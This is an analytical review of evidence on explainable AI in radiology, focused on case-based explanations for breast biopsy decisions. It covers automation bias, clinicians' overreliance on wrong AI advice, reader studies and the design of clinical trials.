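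Individual X-rays show when the method works and when it fails. For two fractures that are hard to diagnose, the system retrieved cases with the same pattern of injury at the same place, which suggested the correct diagnosis. A third fracture was barely visible on a plain X-ray, and the most similar cases the system found had no fracture. For a fourth patient, who had no fracture, the closest case had one. These last two failures, like those with atypical breast masses, happened because the system searches by appearance and the appearance was misleading.

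Cabitza and colleagues estimate that a study would need about 6,000 diagnoses to confirm an effect as small as the one they saw. With 18 X-rays, that would take more than 330 doctors, all judging the same 18 patients, so it would be better to add X-rays.

### Should the verdict be withheld?

Withholding the AI's verdict prevents doctors from following it blindly, but it also deprives them of verdicts that are right. In the chest X-ray experiment by Solomon and colleagues, the AI's diagnosis alone raised physicians' accuracy by 19 percentage points on the images that the AI got right. The experiments without a verdict produced gains of about 0.01 in AUC and two percentage points in accuracy. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the chest X-ray figure leaves out the images that the AI got wrong. Still, the difference suggests that withholding a good verdict could do more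 harm than good. Cabitza and colleagues had no group that saw a verdict, so their experiment can't show that leaving it out reduced overreliance.

The evidence is also discouraging for showing the verdict and relying on similar cases to expose its mistakes. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, adding example images to the diagnosis raised accuracy only when the AI was right. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a 2024 experiment by Gallée and colleagues in which six clinicians saw prototypes together with scores for visual attributes. According to the review, the explanations made the clinicians more confident in the model's predictions whether or not these were correct, and accuracy improved when the model was right and fell when it was wrong. The experiment was very small, and because it combined prototypes with attribute scores, the prototypes may not be responsible for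 these effects. The physicist at Duke also did worse when the AI was wrong.

Similar cases rarely expose a wrong verdict, perhaps because a prototype network computes its verdict from the same resemblances that it displays. If a cancer resembles benign masses, the network will call it benign and show benign masses that look convincingly similar. If the display instead used a separate measure of similarity and showed the closest benign and malignant cases side by side, the radiologist would at least have a chance to notice that the cancers look just as similar. A reader study could test this by comparing the two displays on masses that the model gets wrong.

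Only one study in the following table, by Solomon and colleagues, had an arm in which readers received advice without an explanation, and that study was not about the breast. None of the studies reported whether readers would have recommended a biopsy.

| Study | Readers and cases | Unexplained-advice arm | Biopsy decision | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muramatsu, dissertation | 11 radiologists, 60 breast masses | No | No | AUC about the same |
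| Muramatsu's 2010 study | 11 readers, 100 breast masses | No | No | AUC almost unchanged |
| Muramatsu and colleagues, US group | 10 readers, 100 breast masses | No | No | AUC 0.915 to 0.924 (p = 0.047), mostly from residents |
| Muramatsu and colleagues, Japanese group | 11 readers, the same 100 masses | No | No | AUC 0.913 to 0.925 (p = 0.13) |
| Muramatsu and colleagues, two views | 22 readers, 98 breast masses | No | No | More masses helped than harmed |
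| Mitra and colleagues | 3 readers, 75 breast patients | No | No | Radiologist's estimates unchanged; physicist's worse when the AI was wrong |
| Cabitza and colleagues | 16 orthopaedists, 18 spine X-rays | No | Not applicable | Accuracy 78.8% to 80.9% (p = 0.53) |
| Solomon and colleagues | 69 physicians, chest X-rays | Yes | Not applicable | Example images added about 5 points when the AI was right, none when it was wrong |

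## Measure trust separately from benefit, and include wrong advice

Developers often hope that an explanation will make clinicians trust their AI system more. Greater trust helps patients when the advice is right and harms them when it is wrong, so researchers have to measure trust and benefit separately.

Stated trust is how willing clinicians say they are to rely on the system, for example on a five-point scale. Agreement is the share of cases in which a clinician's final answer matches the AI's. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only if they know the correct diagnoses and include cases that the AI gets wrong.

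Clinicians can give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence supports, a tendency called automation bias. This leads to overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose radiologists answer yes or no on 100 cases and see the AI's advice on each. Without an explanation, they accept 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. A radiologist who rejects the advice gives the opposite answer, so rejecting wrong advice makes her right. The effect of the explanation depends on how often the AI is right:

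| | AI right 80 times, unexplained | AI right 80 times, explained | AI right 60 times, unexplained | AI right 60 times, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 64 | 42 | 48 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 10 | 28 | 20 |
| Radiologists correct | 70 | 74 | 70 | 68 |
| Radiologists agree with AI | 62 | 74 | 54 | 68 |

Accuracy rises from 70 to 74 with the better AI but falls from 70 to 68 with the worse one. Agreement rises with both, by 12 cases with the better AI and 14 with the worse one. A study that measured only agreement would therefore favour the explanation even with the worse AI, where it lowers accuracy.

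If r is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the change in accuracy is:

Change = r × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − r) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

The rises here are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the change is zero when r is two-thirds. Above that, the explanation improves accuracy.

Even then, the explanation hasn't helped radiologists tell right advice from wrong. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrank from 40 points to 30. They became more likely to accept any advice, which raises accuracy when the AI is right 80% of the time. Following all of its advice would have raised accuracy further, to 80 correct answers.

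The example also counts every error equally, but missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose the AI advises against a biopsy for 100 masses, 3 of which are cancers. With the same acceptance rates, radiologists who see the explanation spare about 10 more women with benign masses a biopsy but miss 0.6 more cancers on average. At the 2% threshold, 0.6 missed cancers carry the same weight as 29 unnecessary biopsies, so the explanation does net harm even though 97% of the advice was right. It would break even if about 1% of those masses were cancers.

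Researchers should therefore report four acceptance rates: for right and wrong advice to biopsy, and for right and wrong advice not to.

Researchers also need to know how the same readers would have answered without the AI. If readers accept wrong advice in 10 of 20 cases but would have made the same mistake unaided in 6 of those 10, the advice misled them in only 4.

### What clinicians say about explanations

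People surveyed about their willingness to adopt AI usually favour systems that explain their output. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten radiologists to judge how far lung cancer had spread, with help from a simulated AI system. Each radiologist assessed three patients, with a different kind of explanation for each: a heatmap, a plot of high-level features or a decision tree. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference between systems with and without an explanation, the median willingness to adopt was 5 for the heatmap, 4.5 for the plot and 4 for the decision tree.

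Yet only one staging decision changed after a radiologist saw an explanation, which shows that clinicians can strongly favour a feature that hardly affects their decisions. The explanations may still have been useful, because a radiologist who was already right had no reason to change.

The ratings are also weak evidence of usefulness. Baskerville and colleagues tested them against a baseline of 1, the lowest score on the scale, so any higher score counted in favour of the explanation. All ten participants are co-authors of the paper.

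A breast imaging experiment published in 2022 shows a similar gap between opinion and performance. Four radiologists classified 200 masses as benign or malignant from cropped mammograms. All the masses were BI-RADS category 4 and had biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The radiologists first judged each mass unaided. They then saw a heatmap, the AI's classification and the AI's certainty, one after another, and could change their answer at each step.

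The four radiologists' average accuracy was 75.0% unaided and 77.8% with everything shown. The heatmap alone did not significantly improve accuracy, and 55% of the changes that radiologists based on it alone were wrong. Even so, three of the four considered the heatmap a useful check on the AI's quality. All four said that the AI's certainty affected their trust, and that a certainty of 70–80% with a plausible heatmap led them to revise their first answer. A radiologist who relies on such a percentage needs to know that it is calibrated.

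The gain with the full display is uncertain. The researchers report a gain of 2.8 points, with a spread of 2.3 and a p-value of 0.045. If that spread is the standard deviation across the four readers, a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 6.5 points. The AI was right on about 73% of the masses, slightly fewer than the radiologists, so if the gain is real, the AI's mistakes must have differed somewhat from theirs.

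Trust can also fall while accuracy improves. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps and AI verdicts to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants' accuracy rose by about 13 points when the AI was right and fell by about 5 points when it was wrong, or nearly 10 among students. At those rates, the average gain overall would be between 5 and 6 points. Participants reported less trust at the end of the study than at the beginning, which was reasonable given how often the AI was wrong, but a developer who looked only at the trust scores would have considered the system a failure.

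Clinicians may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs. Researchers should therefore test clinicians' understanding instead of asking them to rate it.

Asking readers why they changed an answer can be more informative than asking how much they trust the system. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed a BI-RADS category sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A rise in confidence may therefore mean that the reader has deferred to the AI without looking at the image again.

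### How far wrong advice misleads mammogram readers

Several experiments have deliberately included wrong advice about mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category:

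| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison exaggerates the harm, though, because the figures in the middle column include the help readers got from right suggestions. Unaided reading would have been a better baseline. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a wrong biopsy decision, since categories 4 and 5 both lead to a biopsy.

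AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers judged 60 screening cases unaided, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the 14 missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, so a typical reader overlooked four or five more of them.

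Readers' median specificity on cases where the AI gave a false alarm rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. They recalled fewer healthy women even though the AI had marked something suspicious.

The scores beside the marks may explain this. The tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. On one normal mammogram, it marked three regions with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked that mammogram for recall unaided, but only two did with the AI. Researchers would classify those marks as a false alarm, but a reader may take a score of 10% as reassurance. Evaluators should therefore analyse the scores a reader saw as well as whether the advice counts as right or wrong.

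Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which always included the AI. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if wrong advice had no particular effect on them. Researchers could check this by measuring sensitivity for the cancers that the AI found, since a general reluctance to recall would lower it there too. Balancing the order of the rounds would also help.

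The researchers also tracked readers' eye movements, but the differences were tiny. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations on those cancers (0.54 against 0.56 seconds). *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, gives these durations for the false alarms instead. The drop in sensitivity is much stronger evidence than the eye movements.

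Wrong advice can affect patient management even when the reader classifies the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined how residents responded to a language model's wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A study that recorded only BI-RADS categories would have missed much of the harm.

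### Whether heatmaps protect readers

If an explanation helps clinicians recognise bad advice, they should follow wrong advice less often with it than without it. Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan reports this effect for heatmaps. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes the experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category. Radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision in half of the altered cases, and after it in the other half:

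| | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first: followed the wrong advice | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Own decision first: changed a right answer to follow the wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The wrong advice misled readers about half as often with heatmaps. The least experienced readers improved most when the advice came first, from 41.7% to 20.0%, although each experience group had only two readers. Even with heatmaps, readers made a wrong decision in nearly one in five altered cases.

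The order of reading could explain some or all of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential and lists the heatmaps last, with at least a month between sessions. If every radiologist followed that order, they had already seen each mammogram twice before they saw the heatmaps, and had spent a whole session with an AI that was often wrong. That experience alone may have made them more sceptical. A fair test would balance the order of the conditions across radiologists.

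The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps more useful to radiologists. They changed the recommendation, but Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the model. Unless they changed the heatmap too, it still reflected the original recommendation, and a radiologist could notice the mismatch. A real error wouldn't provide this clue, because the heatmap and the recommendation would come from the same mistaken computation.

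Some of the remaining errors may not be automation bias. Radiologists reading unaided were wrong on 13.8% of the unaltered cases. An ordinary mistake on an altered case would be counted as following the AI if it happened to match the altered category.

A larger experiment found no such protection. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, gave mammogram readers right and wrong suggestions with no, partial or extensive explanations. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The experiment compared separate groups of readers, so a fixed order of conditions can't explain the result. But the researchers designed the explanations by hand, and a real model's might have worked better or worse.

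Jabbour and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that explanations did not protect clinicians against biased advice. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which ten clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of deliberately misclassified cases, whatever form the explanation took. In an eye-tracking study they cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe, which limits how well explanations can help them catch errors.

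Together, these results outweigh the experiment in Milan, which had few readers and may have used a fixed order. Heatmaps might still reduce overreliance in some settings, but a hospital shouldn't count on them for that. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* sensibly advises residents to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again and not as reassurance.

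### Whether explanations add to unexplained advice

An explanation can improve average accuracy without protecting against wrong advice, as the worked example shows. In dermatology, the cleanest evidence for such an improvement comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). The study asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles on 16 images each, first with only an AI verdict, then with an explanation added. The explanation named features dermatologists use to make this diagnosis and marked them on the image.

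Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. With 16 images, a gain of 2.8 points is about half an image per dermatologist. Counting only how many improved and how many got worse gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

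This study is more informative than most because it compares explained advice with unexplained advice. But the dermatologists saw the explanations on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The statistical test also treats the images as fixed. Senoner and colleagues avoided the order problem by using separate groups, and they also found a gain from heatmaps.

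Other comparisons found little benefit from adding heatmaps to AI predictions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from the heatmap, about 7 more correct answers out of 875, was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmap were wrong. In another study, 16 orthopaedists did no better with heatmaps added than with AI predictions alone.

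Explanations thus sometimes improve on unexplained advice by a few points, but not reliably. The mammogram experiment doesn't add to this evidence, because its four radiologists never saw the verdict without first seeing the heatmap.

### What the counts in a systematic review can show

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They counted how many studies found a positive effect on each outcome:

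| Outcome | Assessments | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review includes studies whose baseline was either reading without AI or AI advice without an explanation, so they did not all test the same thing. Across these mixed comparisons, explanations appear to improve decisions nearly as often as they increase trust. Chance alone is unlikely to account for 23 positive results and only one negative.

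The neurosurgeon study shows why the baseline matters. The review lists the study's rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results for decisions, although 5.2 of those 6 points came from the AI prediction. It also counts the spine X-ray experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, in which the gain was not significant. To learn what explanations contribute, a reader would have to count only the studies that compared explained advice with unexplained advice.

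Counting studies also gives a small gain in a weak study the same weight as a large gain in a strong one. The studies included between 1 and 118 clinicians, with a median of 10, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Researchers may also be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make positive findings look more common than they are.

The totals also don't show whether trust goes with better decisions. According to the review's lists, 24 studies explicitly measured both, but we can't tell from the totals whether the same studies were positive on both. A table that paired the two results for each study would be more useful. Even in a study that was positive on both, trust in wrong advice might have increased along with trust in right advice, as in the worked example.

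The safety row comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance, but it contains only six studies. The reviewers conclude that the good results for trust and understanding may not carry over to safety. They also suggest that example-based explanations are promising against automation bias. Both positive safety results come from studies of such explanations, but those studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians. In the one with 16, the spine experiment, doctors saw no AI verdict, so they could not have relied on one too much.

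The category also includes more than similar past cases. The reviewers' strongest evidence for it comes from 118 participants who preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps. A counterfactual image is the patient's image, altered so that the AI's verdict would change. The participants were not experts, and the advantages the review reports are in understanding, trust and satisfaction. These findings provide little evidence about whether a radiologist who sees real past cases will reject wrong advice.

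### Written explanations from language models

Language models can now put an explanation into fluent sentences, which could make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible, because confident language can suggest more certainty than the output warrants, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. The experiment with residents and wrong risk estimates didn't test it either, since it examined the influence of the estimates and not of written reasons for them.

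The placebo experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, in which the mere presence of text raised confidence, offers a warning, but it didn't test clinicians.

A trial for a biopsy aid could give radiologists the same estimate of cancer risk in three forms: alone, with a written explanation, and with an equally fluent text that contains no information about the mass. The test set should include masses for which the estimate is wrong, along with the explanations the language model actually wrote for them. If radiologists follow wrong estimates more often with either text than with the number alone, the writing is adding to overreliance. The increase with the uninformative text would show how much of that comes from fluency.

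### Designs that might reduce overreliance

The Milan experiment gives little support to the common proposal that radiologists record their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, which AuntMinnieEurope lists among the possible elements of a safer workflow. Wrong advice misled radiologists in 36.1% of altered cases when they saw it first and in 33.9% when they had already decided. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, treating all cases as independent, runs from about 8 points in favour of seeing the advice first to 12 points in favour of deciding first.

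The two percentages also measure slightly different things. When radiologists decided first, the researchers counted only cases where a right answer became wrong. When the advice came first, some of the wrong answers may have been mistakes the radiologists would have made without it. A better comparison would use the final error rate on the same masses under both orders.

Even if deciding before seeing the AI's advice doesn't prevent errors, it leaves a record of the radiologist's own judgement, so researchers can see which decisions the advice changed and whether each change was right. But it takes extra time and may make the first decision less careful.

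Another option is to show advice only on request. A radiologist who is sure of her judgement would then avoid being misled by wrong advice, but she would also miss right advice when she is confidently wrong. For example, if she is sure about 70 of 100 masses but wrong about 5 of those 70, and the AI's advice would have corrected 4 of these errors, she would still make all 5. The experiment with a retrieval tool for CT scans can't show whether optional use reduces overreliance, because the difference it reported was in readers' confidence.

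Ud Din and colleagues describe a "judicial" display that shows evidence for and against a diagnosis. Compared with a single prediction, it improved accuracy among ten clinicians and helped them match their trust to the AI's reliability. This is another reason to test a side-by-side display of benign and malignant cases in a biopsy aid.

Developers can also adjust when the AI gives advice. Chen's team suggests that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers often dismiss false alarms. That fits biopsy decisions, where a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm. But marking more regions slows readers down. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

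Finally, the system could indicate when its advice is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on such a system for screening mammograms, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. Neither figure measures whether radiologists reject more wrong advice when they see the warning. The negative predictive value also means that 5.4% of the negative results were wrong. That rate depends on how many cancers the test set contained, but the same rate among masses that the system called benign in a biopsy clinic would be well above the 2% threshold. A reliability signal for biopsy decisions would have to identify the much smaller group of masses whose risk is below 2%.

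## Test the tool in clinical practice

In a reader study, radiologists' decisions don't affect patient care. An improvement seen there can shrink or disappear in the clinic, so a hospital needs evidence from clinical use before it relies on a biopsy aid.

### Why a laboratory gain may not last

Cancer is rarer in practice than in most reader studies, and this changes how often a warning is right. Suppose a tool flags 90% of cancers and 10% of benign cases:

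| Setting | Share of cases that are cancers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader study with added cancers | 50% | 90% |
| Biopsy list | 30% | 79% |
| Screening | 0.5% | 4% |

Radiologists would use a biopsy aid late in the process, when around a third of the lesions are malignant, so its warnings would be right fairly often. Wrong reassurance is a bigger problem. Suppose that 1% of the masses it advises against biopsying are cancers, and that a radiologist sees two such masses a week. She will be wrongly reassured about once a year, and she may not find out until the patient returns for follow-up. In a reader study with extra AI errors, she might see several wrong reassurances in an afternoon and stay sceptical.

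Radiologists also have less time in the clinic. Screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that automation bias increases in urgent situations, because users can't adequately consider other information. A biopsy decision is rarely that urgent, but a radiologist who is behind with her work may accept the estimate without opening the similar cases.

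Radiologists in the clinic can also consult earlier mammograms and ultrasound, which a reader study may leave out. If ultrasound shows that a mass is a simple cyst, pictures of similar masses on mammograms don't help the radiologist decide whether to biopsy it.

Finally, a radiologist in a study can lower her estimate of the chance of cancer from 3% to 1% without consequences. In the clinic, she has to tell the patient that they will wait six months, and she may be sued if the mass is cancer, so she may biopsy it anyway. The tool could also help more in the clinic than in the study, since radiologists may study the comparison cases more carefully when a real patient depends on the decision.

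### What happened with computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, checked whether it had helped. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009, and used tumour registries to find cancers diagnosed within a year:

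| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Inexperience with CAD doesn't explain the lack of benefit, because leaving out each radiologist's first year of using it made no difference. The lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists was statistically significant, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it is a subgroup finding. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, those would include about 230 cancers, so the 6.3-point gap in sensitivity corresponds to roughly 15 cancers. The study was also observational, and mammograms read with CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

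The early laboratory studies that supported CAD measured whether the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. In practice, radiologists also had to dismiss its false marks. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, for every 1,000 women, CAD would help find one more cancer and produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Missing marks could also mislead radiologists. In an earlier reader study Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to judge a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

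A biopsy aid avoids the many false marks because it assesses only masses that a radiologist is already examining. But a low risk estimate for a cancerous mass could have the same effect as a missing mark.

### What the randomised mammography trials compared

Newer AI did better in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading by two radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.052).

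The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but found before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, which the AI met because the upper limit was below 1.20.

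These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, so the main result depended on fewer than 200 cancers among more than 100,000 women. By a rough calculation, two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. If the true rates had been equal, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of keeping the upper limit below 1.20.

The MASAI trial can't show which part of the AI support helped. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. The control group had neither, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of an explanation.

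Two other Swedish studies tested different uses of AI, but neither compared AI advice with and without explanations. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as an independent third reader and the radiologists didn't see its results, so an explanation could not have influenced their first readings. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial that used AI to choose women for an additional scan.

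### A trial of explained against unexplained advice

To test whether case-based explanations improve biopsy decisions, researchers need a trial in which radiologists get estimates from the same model version, with similar cases randomly assigned to appear beside some of the estimates. A third group without AI would show whether the estimates and similar cases together help.

Smaller tests should come before a large trial. Researchers can first run the tool in "shadow mode", in which it analyses new patients but nobody uses the results for their care. They can then try it live on a small scale. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, say that developers may still modify the system at this stage if they do so safely and report the changes. During this live test, researchers should also record why radiologists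 depart from the advice and how long they take to get used to the tool. The large trial can start with a fixed version once radiologists are used to it.

Randomising individual women is the most efficient design because each radiologist works in both groups, as in a crossover reader study. If a woman has two masses, both should get the same display. The radiologist should record a first assessment, based on all the usual imaging, before the software shows the group and the estimate. This prevents the radiologist from choosing which women get the explanation, and lets researchers limit the trial to masses where the decision is still open, such as those in BI-RADS categories 3 and 4A.

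The drawback is that a radiologist may apply what she learns from explained cases to unexplained ones, making the two groups more alike. This could hide a real reduction in biopsies. It could also hide a rise in missed cancers, because a non-inferiority test is easier to pass when the groups are similar.

Randomising whole clinics avoids this problem but requires more women, because women at the same clinic tend to get similar decisions. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of women per clinic and ρ is the correlation between decisions within a clinic. With 100 women per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so the trial needs nearly three times as many women.

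In the trial, researchers should count biopsies, cancers found by biopsy, and missed cancers. A missed cancer here is a mass that the radiologist sent to follow-up and that turns out to be malignant within two years. Researchers should follow both groups on the same schedule and check cancer registries for women who move to another clinic.

A later cancer doesn't prove that the radiologist made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37. In a biopsy trial, experts who don't know which group a woman was in should decide whether her cancer developed from the original mass or somewhere else in the breast.

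### Why missed cancers determine the sample size

Suppose that with unexplained advice, radiologists biopsy 600 of every 1,000 eligible masses, and 5 per 1,000 turn out to be missed cancers. The researchers hope that similar cases will lower the number of biopsies to 550. A rough formula gives the number of women in each group, assuming one mass per woman:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

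Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two groups. For biopsies, δ is the difference worth detecting. For missed cancers, δ is the largest increase the researchers would accept, and the formula assumes that the true rates are equal. In both cases, the trial has an 80% chance of success if the assumptions hold.

At the 2% threshold, the explanation would do exactly as much harm as good if the 50 biopsies avoided per 1,000 masses included 49 benign masses and one cancer. The trial therefore has to rule out one additional missed cancer per 1,000:

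| Aim | δ | Women per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall in biopsies from 60% to 55% | 0.05 | 1,530 |
| Rule out 5 more missed cancers per 1,000 | 0.005 | 3,120 |
| Rule out 1 more missed cancer per 1,000 | 0.001 | 78,000 |

The tolerable increase in missed cancers is one-fiftieth of the hoped-for fall in biopsies. Because δ is squared, this alone would multiply the required sample by 2,500. But missed cancers are rare, so their variance is about 49 times smaller, and the trial needs about 51 times as many women as it would to detect the fall in biopsies.

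Using net benefit as the outcome hardly reduces the number of women needed. Even if all the avoided biopsies would have been benign, the trial would still need about 75,000 women per group, because missed cancers cause nearly all of the random variation. This figure assumes researchers calculate net benefit from missed cancers rather than found ones. Counting found cancers would require about nine times as many women if 5% of the masses are malignant, because one group will have somewhat more women with cancer by chance, and biopsies will find more cancers in that group whichever display is used.

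Two groups of 78,000 women total 156,000, before allowing for dropouts. In national data from Onega and colleagues, American radiologists recommended about 16 biopsies per 1,000 tomosynthesis screens, so 156,000 recommendations would take almost 10 million screens.

A more realistic trial, with about 3,100 women per group, could show whether explanations reduce biopsies and could probably rule out a doubling of missed cancers, from 5 to 10 per 1,000. But five more missed cancers would outweigh 245 benign biopsies, far more than the 50 spared, so the trial could not show that the explanation does more good than harm. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by pooling trials that define missed cancers the same way. Reader studies with real AI errors could add evidence about false reassurance.

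### What to record after deployment

For every mass, the hospital should store the software version, its estimate, the similar cases it displayed, the radiologist's decisions before and after the advice, and the outcome. Without a record of the displayed cases, nobody can later work out why a radiologist found wrong advice convincing.

A count of overrides, cases where the radiologist rejects the tool's advice, means little by itself. If she biopsies a mass against the tool's advice, pathology shows within days or weeks whether she was right, but if she accepts advice not to biopsy, an error may take months or years to appear. Early records will therefore contain much more evidence about her overrides than about the times she wrongly accepted advice not to biopsy.

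The log should also record whether the radiologist opened the explanation, how long she kept it open, and whether she changed her decision afterwards. If radiologists open explanations often but almost never change a decision, the explanations may be taking up radiologists' time without helping patients.

Biopsy yield, the share of biopsies that find cancer, fluctuates a lot at a single clinic. With a true yield of 36% and 50 biopsies in a quarter, the observed yield will usually fall between 23% and 49%. A hospital should track yield over longer periods, along with the number of biopsies and the cancers found at follow-up, because yield can rise even when cancers are missed.

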